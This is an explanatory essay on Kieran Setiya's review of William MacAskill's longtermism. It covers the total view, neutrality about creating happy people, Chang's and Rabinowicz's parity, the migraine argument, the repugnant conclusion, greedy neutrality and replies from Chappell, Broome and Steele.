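# Kieran Setiya's critique of MacAskill's longtermism in "The New Moral Mathematics"

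## MacAskill's argument and what Setiya's review disputes

Longtermism is the view that making the long-term future go better is a key moral priority today. The Scottish philosopher William MacAskill made the case for it to a general audience in *What We Owe the Future*, which Basic Books published in the United States on 16 August 2022. MacAskill teaches at Oxford and is a leading figure in effective altruism, a movement and research field devoted to finding the best ways to help others. Most of his book is about history and risk, including the abolition of slavery, engineered pandemics, artificial intelligence and the collapse of civilisations. Plant (2023) observes in a review for *Utilitas* that only chapters 8 and 9 discuss ethics in any depth.

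Kieran Setiya, a philosopher at MIT, responded to those chapters in *The New Moral Mathematics* (2022), a review published in Boston Review on 15 August, the day before the book came out. He had already written about the ethics of creating people in *The Ethics of Existence* (2014), where he considered a would-be parent who can either wait or have a child now who would have a serious disability but a good and happy life. In the review, he argues that MacAskill's promised moral revolution rests on "contentious, counterintuitive claims" in population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist.

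### The three premises

MacAskill's case has three premises: future people count, there could be a lot of them, and we can make their lives go better. He considers them simple and not particularly controversial.

To support the first claim, MacAskill imagines dropping a glass bottle on a hiking trail. If a child will later cut herself on the shards, the hiker has the same reason to clear them up whether the accident happens next week or in a hundred years. MacAskill allows that people may give extra weight to family and friends, and to those who have benefited them. He claims only that future people matter significantly.

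The second premise is about how many people are still to come. A typical mammalian species lasts around a million years. If humanity does the same and keeps its present size, MacAskill estimates that there will be eighty trillion future people, ten thousand for every person now alive. The Earth may stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and if humanity survives that long, he estimates a million future people for every person now alive.

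Under the third premise, MacAskill distinguishes two ways of helping, which are preventing permanent catastrophes such as extinction and changing civilisation's course so that life is better while it lasts. He writes that "ensuring survival increases the quantity of future life; trajectory changes increase its quality". City Journal's review of the book suggests picturing this as a line on a graph. Survival makes the line longer, a better trajectory makes it higher, and MacAskill wants the largest possible area underneath. That area measures total well-being only if the line's height represents everyone's well-being added together, so either a larger population or a happier one raises the line.

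### From better lives to more lives

MacAskill then concludes that we should do what we can to ensure that future civilisation will be big. He starts with the decision to have children. Schliesser (2023), in *Good Breeding, Population Ethics and all that*, quotes his argument that children grow up to pay taxes, build infrastructure and develop new ideas. MacAskill adds that life is good for the children themselves if it goes well enough, and he opposes any limit on contraception or abortion. He makes a much bolder claim about civilisations, in a line that Hyde (2023) picks out in *The Problem with Longtermism*: a civilisation "twice as long or twice as large" is twice as good. Chapter 8 ends with what he calls "a moral case for space settlement", a phrase that *The Colonialism of William MacAskill's What We Owe the Future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises.

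The three premises do not establish MacAskill's conclusion. Someone who worries about climate change can accept all of them, and want whoever is alive in 2200 to live well, without any opinion on whether there should be two billion such people or twenty billion. Plant attributes the problem to the phrase "future people". A particular child who is going to walk down the trail counts just as a present person does, but the existence of almost everyone in the far future depends on what people do now. Plant thinks MacAskill needs the premise that these hypothetical people count, and expects more readers to balk at it.

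The total view would fill the gap. It holds that an outcome is as good as the sum of well-being in it, so each added happy life makes the outcome better. If N people have an average well-being of w, the outcome is worth N × w. Doubling the population at the same average doubles the value, and doubling the number of centuries doubles it again. On this view, the loss from extinction is the total well-being of all the lives that would have followed. This is why MacAskill writes that population ethics "greatly affects how we should evaluate the end of civilisation".

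MacAskill's view is slightly weaker than the total view. Because he is uncertain which moral theory is right, he sets a low but positive "critical level", and an added life improves the world only by the amount its well-being exceeds that level. Suppose future lives have a well-being of 50. With a critical level of 5, each adds 45 to the value of the world, close to the 50 it would add on the total view. With a critical level of 45, each adds only 5, a tenth of the total view's figure, and the case for a big civilisation weakens accordingly. Because MacAskill's critical level is low, Plant treats his position as the total view for practical purposes, but notes that higher levels progressively weaken longtermism.

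Schliesser thinks people can want civilisation to have a long future without appealing to a theory of well-being, for example because they care about the arts and sciences or the elimination of hunger. Such reasons support keeping civilisation going, but give much less support to the idea that twice as many people would be twice as good. MacAskill needs the total view, or a similar one, to support that idea.

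Many philosophers start from the opposite view, known as the intuition of neutrality, that adding a person with a good enough life makes the world neither better nor worse in itself. The person's effects on others still count, for example if she delights her parents or invents a vaccine. The slogan for this view comes from the philosopher Jan Narveson, who wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". If he was right, the absence of eighty trillion happy people is not a loss in itself, and the argument for survival loses most of its force.

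MacAskill has since moved towards the argument for improving the quality of the future, which depends less directly on the value of adding people. In *Better Futures* (2025), he argues there is more to gain from making the future flourish than from making sure it happens.

The total view has its own well-known problem, the repugnant conclusion, which says that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Suppose world A has 10 billion people, each with a well-being of 100, for a total of 1 trillion. World Z has 2 trillion people, each with a well-being of 1, just enough to make life worth living, for a total of 2 trillion. On the total view Z is the better world, although every life in it is far worse than any life in A. Raising the well-being of A does not help, since a still larger Z will have a higher total. *Population Ethics*,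 a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, points out that most people accept some trade of quality for quantity. Almost everyone would prefer our world of 8 billion to a world containing a single, slightly happier person. But many cannot accept that the trade has no limit.

### Eight trillion lives

Setiya opens his review with a calculation that shows how much MacAskill's argument depends on large numbers. He supposes that humanity survives for another million years with a tenth of today's population, or 800 million people. If each life lasts about a century, that makes ten thousand successive populations, or 8 trillion people. This estimate is a tenth of the figure in MacAskill's first chapter.

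Suppose someone can either save a million people today or cut the probability of premature extinction by 0.0001 percentage points, which is one in a million. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The cut is worth 8 trillion divided by a million, or 8 million expected lives, against 1 million lives for certain. A utilitarian should therefore choose the cut and let a million people die. The two options would have equal expected value if the future held only 1 trillion people, and even Setiya's cautious figure is eight times that.

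The dispute is over whether the 8 million and the 1 million are the same kind of gain, as the calculation assumes. The million people are alive and will die without help. Almost none of the 8 trillion have been born, so "saving" them means causing them to exist. Someone who accepts neutrality would leave them out and count only the people whom extinction would kill. A catastrophe today would kill 8 billion people, so cutting the risk by one in a million saves 8,000 of them in expectation. With the same probabilities, saving a million people is then more than a hundred times better.

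Thorstad (2023) also questions the probabilities. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, he finds that estimates of this sort often go wrong by using cumulative risk rather than the risk in a given period, and by ignoring background risk and population dynamics. Background risk, the danger that remains after one threat has passed, is enough to overturn the example. If humanity faces a 1 percent chance of extinction in every century, it can expect about a hundred more centuries, not ten thousand. At 800 million people a century, that is 80 billion lives, and one millionth of that is 80,000, well short of a million. Thorstad concludes that such corrections might lower the value of reducing existential risk enough to threaten the case for it.

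Thorstad's corrections concern how many future lives to expect. Setiya's objection doesn't depend on that number, because he doubts that creating those lives is a gain of the kind MacAskill supposes.

### Utilitarianism and bounded altruism

The uncomfortable verdict can't be blamed on utilitarianism alone. Setiya describes utilitarianism as requiring people to maximise expected total well-being, and he finds it radically counterintuitive as an account of the whole of morality. It forbids people to give more weight to their own interests, or those of the people they love, than to the interests of strangers. It also permits any effective means. If killing a million people would cut the risk of extinction by one in a million, and had no other bad effects, the utilitarian ought to kill them.

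Effective altruists need not believe any of this, though some do. Setiya calls theirs a "bounded altruism", in which they can respect other people's rights, care more for their own children and keep most of their money. For example, members of Giving What We Can, which MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord helped to found in 2009, pledge at least 10 percent of their income to charity. Within that 10 percent, however, MacAskill wants donors to add up benefits, subtract harms and weigh the odds, as a utilitarian would. Setiya cites an estimate that about $46 billion was committed to effective altruism.

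So a bounded altruist refuses to kill the million but must still choose between rescuing a million people and reducing the risk of extinction. A donor who pays to reduce the risk kills nobody. She has chosen one good cause over another, and she seems to have chosen well if the 8 million expected lives count like the 1 million. Rejecting utilitarianism does not settle whether they do. Setiya accepts this when he says that the arithmetic of well-being may be a vital part of ethics, even if it is not the whole.

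The philosopher Richard Chappell develops this point in *Puzzles for Everyone*, a reply to Setiya and other critics. He argues that any complete moral theory includes some duty to do good and therefore needs an account of how the quantity of life trades against its quality. He adds that MacAskill's longtermism is much weaker than total utilitarianism, which fits the concessions to family and reciprocity in the first chapter of MacAskill's book.

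### The step Setiya rejects

Setiya does not dispute the three premises. He agrees that they are simple and says that most people concerned about the effects of climate change would accept them. He objects to the "unexpected ends" to which MacAskill takes them, above all the demand for a big civilisation. He defends neutrality against the total view, interpreting "neither better nor worse" as parity, which means that two options are comparable but neither is better and they are not exactly equal. He also disputes how much worse extinction would be than a disaster that spared a few survivors, and faults MacAskill for taking nuclear war and extreme warming too calmly.

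Boston Review introduced Setiya's piece by saying that MacAskill "implies" that long-term survival matters more than preventing suffering and death in the short term, and that his "arguments are shaky". "Implies" is fair, because the book calls the long term only *a* key priority. Hyde notes that MacAskill has defended the stronger claim, that it is the principal one, in other work with the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Setiya's tone is friendlier than the magazine's. He calls *What We Owe the Future* "an instructive, intelligent book" and finds it densely researched but surprisingly light to read, though he cautions that "a moral arithmetic is only as good as its axioms".

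Chappell thinks Setiya gives readers too few axioms to choose from. According to him, Setiya offers total utilitarianism or neutrality, rejects the first because it leads to the repugnant conclusion, and mentions no drawback to the second. There are positions in between, on which excellent lives improve the world but barely tolerable ones do not. A philosopher who held one of them could reject world Z and still think the loss of a flourishing future a very great loss. To turn such a reader against MacAskill, Setiya has to show that even an excellent new life makes the world no better.

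## Whether it is good to create happy people

Qizilbash points out in *On Parity and the Intuition of Neutrality* that Narveson immediately qualified his slogan by saying he was neutral about making happy people "as a public policy". Narveson thought couples should decide for themselves whether to have children, but that they had a duty not to have a child if they could predict it would be miserable.

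In *Should We Value Population?*, the philosopher John Broome (2005) restated the slogan as a claim about which worlds are better. On his version, adding a person whose well-being falls within a "neutral range" makes the world neither better nor worse. Lives full of suffering fall below the range, and adding one makes the world worse. Some people think extremely good lives fall above it and make the world better, but Broome allows that the range may have no upper limit.

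Broome shares the intuition and thinks it affects far more than decisions about having children. When safer roads save lives, many of the survivors later have children and grandchildren, whose combined well-being is much greater than that of the people saved. Yet he knew of no economist who had counted the descendants' well-being when valuing road safety. Overcrowding can't explain the omission, because existing people use up resources too, and nobody concludes that we should stop trying to keep them alive.

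### The migraine argument

MacAskill argues that neutrality conflicts with a judgement almost everyone accepts. Wolfendale (2022), in *practical reasoning*, a thread of posts about the book, summarises the case. A woman has a vitamin deficiency, and any child she conceives before taking supplements will suffer from migraines. She and her partner can have no child, have a child with migraines now, or wait and have a child without them. The argument then runs as follows:

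1. Both children would have good lives, so by neutrality each is exactly as good as no child.
2. If two things are each exactly as good as a third, they are exactly as good as each other.
3. So having the child with migraines is exactly as good as having the child without them.
4. But having the child without migraines is plainly better.
5. So neutrality is false.

The fourth step is hard to deny, although the two children would be different people. The child with migraines can't complain that her parents should have waited, because then she would never have existed. Most people still think her parents should have waited.

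Broome had used the same reasoning in 2005. He compared a world of four people with two worlds that each contain a fifth, who is better off in one than in the other. If, in both cases, adding her is exactly as good as not adding her, the two larger worlds must be equally good, but they obviously aren't. He concluded that if "neutral" means "equally good", adding a person can be neutral at no more than one level of well-being. Adding anyone above that level makes the world better, and adding anyone below it makes the world worse.

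### Setiya's reply

Setiya rejects the first step. He takes neutrality to mean that childlessness is "on a par" with having a child whose life would go well enough, but denies that this makes the two equally good. In an analogy he calls frivolous, being a philosopher is on a par with being a poet, but it doesn't follow that being a philosopher is equally good whatever the pay.

The analogy depends on the two careers not being exactly equal. If they were equal, an extra hundred dollars a year would make philosophy the better choice, but most people torn between the two would still be torn. So the philosopher's job is on a par with the poet's at either salary, even though it is better at the higher salary than at the lower one. The philosopher Ruth Chang introduced parity as a fourth relation, alongside better, worse and equal, to describe such cases.

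Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, gives an example that fits the couple's choice. Two people exist in any case, with well-being of 2 and 3. A third person may never exist, or may exist with well-being of 4 or 5. Under neutrality, the outcome without a third person is on a par with each of the other two, and the outcome with 5 can still be better than the one with 4.

A model by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, which Qizilbash sets out, shows why no contradiction is hiding here. Suppose each life adds to the value of the world the amount by which its well-being exceeds some neutral level. Suppose also that morality doesn't settle the level, and permits any figure from 1 to 10. Here is the value that the child adds at two of the permitted levels:

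| Neutral level | No child | Child at 4 | Child at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | +2 | +3 |
| 8 | 0 | −4 | −3 |

The child at 5 ranks above the child at 4 in both rows, and would at any other level. Having no child ranks last in the first row and first in the second. Rabinowicz counts one option as better than another if it is higher in every permissible ranking, and two options as on a par if permissible rankings order them differently. By those definitions, the child at 5 is better than the child at 4, and having no child is on a par with both.

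This also has sensible implications for the couple. Suppose they may choose any option that is not worse than another available option. They may stay childless or wait, but not conceive now, because waiting is better. If waiting were impossible, they could have the child with migraines.

For this reply to work, Setiya also has to assume that a better-off child makes for a better outcome even when nobody gains by the change. He needs this assumption because the couple are choosing between different children, whereas in Broome's example the same fifth person is better off in one world than in the other. Parity doesn't imply this principle but is compatible with it. Steele observes that neutrality can be combined with various ways of comparing populations of the same size, including adding up their well-being. The principle also matters for climate policy, since almost any large policy changes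 who is conceived. Without it, a neutralist could not say that a cooler planet in 2200 is better because the people living there are better off than the different people who would have lived on a hotter one.

Broome himself accepted that this kind of reply answers the argument. He wrote that being neither better nor worse is not a transitive relation, so the false conclusion no longer follows. He still rejected neutrality, but because it is "greedy", meaning that neutral additions can cancel out gains and losses to people who exist anyway. MacAskill needs an objection of that sort, because the migraine argument works only against someone who thinks neutral means equal in value.

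### The dispute over transitivity

In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Puzzles for Everyone*, one commenter complained that Setiya's reply "completely ignores that this view violates transitivity". A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. Chappell, who opposes neutrality, defended Setiya on this point, answering that Chang's parity relations are meant to be non-transitive.

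Chappell is right, and many ordinary relations behave the same way. Oxford may be within sixty miles of London, and London within sixty miles of Cambridge, without Oxford being within sixty miles of Cambridge. Nobody thinks this makes distance incoherent. But a failure of transitivity in "better than" would be alarming, since A could then be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, question the transitivity of "better than". Setiya doesn't have to, because the only judgement of betterness in his reply is that 5 is better than 4, and one such judgement can't form a cycle.

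The result is still odd. A couple planning to wait for the healthy child could decide to have no child, which is on a par with their plan. They could then change their minds and conceive immediately, which is on a par with having no child. Neither change made things worse, yet the outcome is worse than the one they first planned. The same can happen to a philosopher who becomes a poet and then returns to philosophy on a lower salary. People who accept parity have to consider their whole sequence of choices and avoid ending up with an option worse than one they gave up. This complication comes with every use of parity, so it doesn't count specially against neutrality about births.

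### Replies that do without parity

Wolfendale called the migraine argument "truly, characteristically bad", but for a different reason from Setiya's. He argues that the couple have no duty to have a child, but if they have one, they ought to conceive it in a way that avoids the migraines. He thinks MacAskill misses this conditional obligation by treating every choice as picking from a ranked list of outcomes.

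Wolfendale and Setiya agree about what the couple should do, and both deny that the preference for waiting has any bearing on whether to have children at all. But Setiya accepts MacAskill's question about which outcomes are better and answers it with a fourth relation, parity, while Wolfendale objects to making everything depend on that question. His objection therefore doesn't remove the contradiction for someone who thinks that the three outcomes can be ranked and that neutral means equal. The obligation to wait if they have a child follows from parity on the rule described above, but a total utilitarian can accept it too.

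Broome ends his paper with a suggestion closer to Wolfendale's, that the intuition may really be about responsibility. On this view, a couple who could improve the world by having a child do nothing wrong if they choose not to. That would protect the couple's freedom, but it wouldn't help Setiya much against longtermism. If new happy lives improve the world, their absence after extinction is still a loss, even if nobody had a duty to create them.

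Others have tried to keep the idea that neutral means equal. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, holds that a world without an additional child can be exactly as good as a world with one, but only under certain restrictions. One version requires that no other outcome would be better for the added person. This deals with Broome's fifth person, because adding her at the lower level isn't neutral if she could have had the higher one. It helps less with the migraine case, because no available outcome is better for that child. Roberts allows that the restriction can take other forms, and says that adding happy people can make things worse even when it is worse for nobody. Anyone who extended the restriction to the migraine case would have to explain how this can be so, whereas parity handles both cases in the same way.

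### Before and after birth

Parents are generally glad that their children exist, and most people are glad to have been born, which can make neutrality seem cold. Chappell appeals to this gladness in the forum discussion, and it is natural to infer that creating these people made the world better. Setiya resists this inference. He holds that we should welcome people once they are born, but that we need not have seen their creation beforehand as an improvement.

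Setiya's earlier work on procreation, *The Ethics of Existence*, provides a good test case, in which a would-be parent could avoid having a disabled child by delaying conception for just two months. The parent has no urgent reason to have a child now, and the delay won't affect how many children they eventually have. People with the disability don't regret existing, though they face hardships they would rather have avoided.

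Suppose the parent goes ahead anyway, and comes to love the child and be glad he was born. This gladness makes sense, but it doesn't show that having him was better than waiting, because the parent would have been just as glad of the other child. If gladness afterwards proved that a birth was better than the alternative, each child's birth would be better than the other's, which is impossible. So it can be right to welcome someone even if having them was not the better option beforehand.

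Thomas Nagel reached a similar view in his London Review of Books review of R. Jay Wallace's *The View from Here*, a book about affirmation and regret. A pregnant woman may know that she would love a disabled child and would be unable to regret its birth. Nagel denies that this gives her a reason now to continue the pregnancy. He sees "a painful clash of perspectives here, but no inconsistency".

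The clash may arise because the parent later knows much more about what there is to love. In *Retrospection*, Setiya (2016) defends a principle he calls "specificity," which holds that it can be rational to respond more strongly to the facts that give us reasons than to the mere fact that such reasons exist. Before conception, a parent knows only that a child would have some qualities worth cherishing. Years later, she knows this child's jokes and his way of telling a story. Her attitude can reasonably change even if the outcomes compare as they did before.

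The word "should" creates a difficulty, because on Rabinowicz's definition one outcome is better than another if we are required to prefer it. If, once the child is born, everyone is required to prefer the world with him in it, then that world is better and the two worlds are not on a par. Setiya could say that it becomes better only when the child is born, but then the value of an outcome would depend on when someone judges it. Broome finds this sort of relativism very implausible, because a person could do what she ought to do and later be obliged to undo it only because time had passed.

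Treating welcoming as an attitude toward the person is more promising. A parent can love her son and be glad of him without holding that everyone must rank the world with him above the world without him. A commenter in the forum discussion made a similar suggestion about gratitude for one's own life, noting that someone can be grateful for being introverted without thinking it morally important to create more introverts.

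Understood in this way, Setiya's change of standpoint is coherent, but it does not settle the main dispute. The disability case shows that gladness is poor evidence of an improvement, though a birth may still be an improvement. A total utilitarian can accept everything Setiya says about parents and still believe that each happy child makes the world better.

### Whether parity is a "fudge"

Although the view is consistent, Broome doubts that there is any good reason to believe it. Qizilbash reports that Broome thinks neutrality is most naturally understood as equality, and that switching to another relation "looks like a fudge" unless someone can explain why it applies. Philosophy and poetry are hard to compare exactly because they offer different kinds of achievement. But when only one value is at stake, as with two glasses of lemonade that we value for the pleasure of drinking them, "neither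 better nor worse" normally means equal. The only value Broome can see at stake in adding a person is the number of people, if that is a value at all.

Qizilbash answers that parity can arise even within a single value. An excellent French meal and an excellent Italian one may both matter only for the pleasure they give, yet slightly improving the sauce on one needn't make it the better meal. Comparing a life with no life at all might be similarly complex. Setiya's essay *Creation: Pro(-) and Con*, in The Hedgehog Review, suggests a possible source of this complexity when it describes parents as giving their children the gift of life while imposing terrible burdens on them. But this mixture of good and bad doesn't by itself explain why creating someone should be different, because existing people's lives are also mixed and we have no trouble saying that a happier life is better for them.

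Setiya's analogy also supports less than he needs. A small rise leaves the philosopher and the poet on a par, but an enormous one might not, and a superb French meal is better than a merely excellent Italian one. On the version of parity that Qizilbash calls "rough equality", any significant improvement to one option makes it better than the other. If births work like this, a mediocre life may be on a par with no life, while a flourishing one makes the world better. In the table above, a child with well-being of 50 would improve the world at every permitted neutral level. MacAskill could accept such a neutral range and still want a big civilisation, as long as its people flourished.

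Setiya concludes, in a line Steele quotes, that "the extra lives don't make the world a better place, all by themselves". This conclusion requires a range with no upper limit. Qizilbash shows that a modified parity view can allow such a range, so the idea is consistent, but the examples of careers and meals give us no reason to believe it.

A better reason might be that happiness matters *for* people, and so gives us reason to make someone happy only if she exists. Nebel, in *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, develops an idea of this kind using "conditional goods", things that are good only if some condition holds. He starts with an asymmetry in the value of early death, then extends his account of it to the view that a miserable life is worse for a person than never existing, but a happy life is not better for her. This view would apply to excellent lives as much as to mediocre ones,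 which is what Setiya needs. But it concerns what is better for a person, and Setiya would still have to argue that adding a happy person does not make the world better. Nebel also says he aims only to explain how the asymmetry "could possibly be true".

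## How bad extinction would be, and the repugnant conclusion

Parity makes neutrality consistent but doesn't show that it is true. Setiya offers two reasons for preferring neutrality to the total view. One is that the total view leads to the repugnant conclusion. The other comes from comparing world peace, a disaster that kills almost everyone, and extinction.

### Peace, near-extinction and extinction

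In a passage Steele quotes, Setiya says most of us rank world peace above the death of 99 percent of the world's population, and that disaster above extinction. He thinks many people would see a greater gap between peace and the disaster than between the disaster and extinction, but longtermists disagree with them.

The comparison comes from *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher who did most to found population ethics. Parfit considered three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the gap between peace and the 99 percent war was greater than the gap between the two wars, but he thought they were badly mistaken.

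With 8 billion people alive, a disaster that kills 99 percent of them kills 7.92 billion, and extinction kills 80 million more. If we count only these deaths, the gap between peace and the disaster is 99 times as large as the gap between the disaster and extinction. But suppose the survivors of the disaster would repopulate the planet and have the 8 trillion successors in Setiya's opening calculation. If we count those successors too, the gap between the disaster and extinction is about a thousand times as large as the gap between peace and the disaster.

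This reversal depends on the population recovering. Setiya reports that a study MacAskill commissioned concluded that society would probably survive even a war that killed 99 percent of people. But society could survive without returning to its old numbers. If the population stayed at 1 percent of what it would have been, the disaster would also prevent 99 percent of future lives, and a total utilitarian would agree with Setiya about which gap is larger.

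Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden studied three economic models of how fertility responds to a disaster and found that they don't guarantee the population will recover. Alexandrie summarises their work in Tremlett's *Summary thread* (2025), a forum discussion in which contributors to a book on longtermism introduce their chapters. If a disaster kills people but leaves buildings and machines intact, as a pandemic might, only the Malthusian model clearly predicts recovery. If it destroys people, capital and natural resources in equal proportion, none of the models does. So people could share Setiya's ranking because they doubt that humanity would recover, whatever they think about the value of new lives.

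In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested the ranking on 2,507 people drawn from the British public, the American public and British students. They asked participants to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. In a British sample, about 23 percent of those who read the plain version thought the difference between 80 percent dying and everyone dying was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80 percent dying. More people gave this answer when the catastrophes sterilised their victims instead of killing them, or when the victims were zebras. The share reached about 77 percent when the researchers described a future for the survivors that was far better than the present.

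These results support Setiya's claim about what many people think, but they are poor evidence for neutrality. If people were neutral about even excellent new lives, it should matter little to them whether extinction prevents an ordinary future or a wonderful one. The researchers suggest instead that people focus on the immediate deaths and think little about the long term.

Experiments on neutrality itself are less favourable to Setiya. *Population Ethical Intuitions* (Caviola and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants, who tended to think it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. This conflicts with Broome's description of neutrality as "our commonest intuition". Participants also cared about average well-being as well as the total, so they were not consistent total utilitarians. Some preferred adding suffering people to a miserable world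 if that raised the average. That judgement is hard to defend, and a neutralist could fairly say that philosophers shouldn't settle the matter by polling people, but then Setiya can't rely much on what "many" would see.

### Chappell's reply

The repugnant conclusion does not depend on surveys in this way, and Setiya treats it as enough to dismiss the total view. Chappell calls this a false choice and also argues, in *Puzzles for Everyone*, that neutrality has worse implications than the total view.

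Chappell argues that if adding happy people never improves the world, a future utopia of billions of flourishing people is no better, in prospect, than a barren rock. A good enough party for the people already alive could then more than make up for the end of humanity. Chappell asks readers who find that trade appealing to imagine Cleopatra making it two thousand years ago, in which case no one born since would have existed.

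In the forum discussion, a commenter objected that the example is persuasive because we already exist. When we imagine Cleopatra's choice, we picture losing our own lives, but people who never exist lose nothing. The commenter also pointed out that most people have other reasons to want humanity to continue. They plant trees and contribute to science partly because they expect someone to come after them. Neutrality would recommend an empty future only if nobody cared about such things. This makes the barren rock less of a practical worry, but it doesn't answer Chappell's complaint that the happiness of the people in utopia should count for something too.

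Chappell also denies that neutrality solves the original problem. Neutrality implies that the vast, drab world Z is on a par with the excellent world A, not better than it. But anyone who finds Z repugnant presumably wants to say that it is worse.

Parfit's route to the repugnant conclusion, the mere addition paradox, shows why. It starts with world A and adds a separate group of people who are somewhat less happy but still very glad to be alive. It then makes the two groups equally happy while raising both total and average well-being. Repeating these steps eventually leads to Z. On the total view, every step is an improvement. A neutralist says that each addition leaves the world on a par with the one before, so the chain shows only that Z is not worse than A, not that it is better.

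Chappell therefore wants a theory on which utopia is better than both Z and the barren rock. The total view ranks utopia above the rock but not above Z, and neutrality ranks it above neither. He sees more hope in "variable value" views, on which extra happy lives add less and less as the population grows. Suppose a world's value is its average well-being multiplied by a factor for size, which is 1 for 10 billion people and cannot exceed 2. Then A, with an average of 100, is worth 100. Z, with an average of 1, is worth at most 2, and the barren rock is worth nothing. His other candidate is perfectionism, which gives special weight to the best things in life, so that no amount of drab existence can replace them.

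He admits that these views have serious problems. A variable value view can make the worth of a new life depend on how many people live in places that life will never affect. Such a view would also be awkward for MacAskill, because if the factor for population size levels off, a civilisation twice as large is no longer twice as good, though extinction is still a great loss.

Finally, Chappell argues that the same puzzle arises within a single life. If a life's value is the sum of the value of its moments, then a long enough life of moments barely worth having is better for the person living it than a century in utopia. That seems as wrong as preferring Z to A. Being neutral about extra time doesn't solve the puzzle, because then early death would do no harm and years of bliss would be no better than never having them. We need some other way to trade quality against quantity within a life,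 and Chappell asks why we shouldn't use it for populations as well.

A neutralist can reply that a person who dies young misses out on the years she would have had, but nobody misses out by never being conceived. That is a good reason to treat lives and moments differently, and it protects neutrality from refutation by analogy. But it doesn't defend Setiya's use of the repugnant conclusion. If another theory can deal with the drab life, it can probably deal with world Z, in which case avoiding Z is no reason to become a neutralist.

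*Puzzles for Some*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects Chappell's demand for a theory. The reply accepts that some worlds are better than others, but doubts that a single ranking by total welfare applies in every context. Parfit's argument assumes that welfare can vary in small, regular steps and that the bars on a diagram can be matched to actual societies. Someone who makes neither assumption can judge concretely described worlds one at a time, and needs to give an explanation only if those judgements conflict.

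Chappell responded that this gives up on ethical theory rather than offering a better one. He may be right, but a person can reasonably give up on theory. Doing so gives Setiya little help, though, because he needs the general claim that extra good lives don't make the world better, and someone who judges worlds case by case is free to prefer utopia to both Z and the barren rock.

### Greedy neutrality

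That general claim faces a further problem, which Broome called greediness. Steele illustrates it with an example she takes from Rabinowicz. The numbers give each person's well-being, and a dash means that the third person never exists:

- D = (3, 4, –)
- E = (3, 4, 1)
- F = (3, 3, 3)
- G = (3, 3, –)

E is D with a third person added, so neutrality puts D and E on a par. In the same way, F is on a par with G. But F is better than E, because it has the same number of people, a higher total and a more equal distribution.

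From D to F, one of the original people drops from 4 to 3, and the only other change is the addition of a third person, which is supposed to be neutral. A loss plus a neutral change ought to make things worse. Yet if D were better than F, it would also be better than E, since F is better than E. Neutrality rules that out, so D is not better than F, which means the added life has cancelled the loss.

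A gain to one of the original people can also fail to make the outcome better. Moving from G to E raises one of them from 3 to 4 and adds a third person at 1. If E were better than G, then F, which is better than E, would also be better than G. But F and G are on a par, so E is not better than G.

Appealing to the non-transitivity of parity, which saved Setiya from the migraine argument, doesn't help him here. Nothing in the example assumes that two outcomes on a par with a third are on a par with each other. It needs only "better than" to be transitive, and Setiya has given no reason to doubt that. Rabinowicz's own model gives the same result. These are the values of the four worlds when each life counts by the amount it exceeds the neutral level:

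| Neutral level | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | −1 | −4 | −3 | −2 |

F ranks above E in both rows. But D ranks below F in the first row and above it in the second, while E ranks above G in the first and below it in the second. If both levels are permissible, D and F are on a par, and so are E and G.

Broome thought this made neutrality useless for thinking about climate change. Global warming will probably change the number of people who ever live. If that change is neutral, he argued, it will offset the harm, and we will have to conclude that warming is probably "not bad, but neutral". Steele thinks he assumes an unusually greedy version of neutrality, one that compares even populations of the same size by asking how particular people fare. She mostly works with a milder version that compares them by total well-being. An added life can then offset a loss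 only if it is good enough to make up the difference. The losses can still be severe: a world of (1, 1, 6) is not worse than D, although the original two people have lost 5 of their 7 units between them.

Steele applies the same reasoning to Setiya's ranking. Neutrality shrinks the gap between the 99 percent disaster and extinction, as Setiya wants, because the trillions of later people no longer count in favour of survival. But it also makes peace and extinction "incommensurable", her word for what Setiya calls parity, even though peace is far better for everyone now alive and the people who come later have excellent lives.

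An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose that in extinction each of the 8 billion people alive today would lose 40 units of well-being, or 320 billion in all, and that peace would be followed by 8 trillion happy successors. Imagine a third outcome, replacement, in which everyone alive today fares as badly as in extinction, but the 8 trillion are still born and each is one unit happier than under peace.

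1. Replacement is better than peace, because it has the same number of people and a higher total.
2. Replacement is on a par with extinction, because it differs only by the addition of good lives.
3. If peace were better than extinction, replacement would be better than extinction too.
4. So peace is not better than extinction.

This contradicts the ranking Setiya began with. It also corrects Chappell's point about the party. On Setiya's version of neutrality, a party followed by extinction would be on a par with a flourishing future, not better than it, because the missing lives would also keep the pleasure of the party from making the outcome better. This result is less shocking than Chappell's, but still uncomfortable.

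The argument depends on two of Steele's assumptions. The first is that the neutral range has no upper limit, which Setiya must also assume to resist the case for a big, flourishing civilisation. The second is that gains to later people can outweigh losses to people alive now. Setiya could give existing people more weight, but the argument would work again if the successors were happier still. To block it, he would have to say that no gain to future people, however large, could outweigh the present generation's losses, which is hard to reconcile with his agreement that future people count.

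In the abstract of her talk, published by the Institute for Futures Studies (2022), Steele says there is "no easy escape" through neutrality and advises critics of longtermism to challenge its empirical assumptions instead. She finds it plausible that large numbers of future lives could matter in principle, but less obvious that our ordinary choices affect them. In the talk itself, she allowed that some version of neutrality might be defended.

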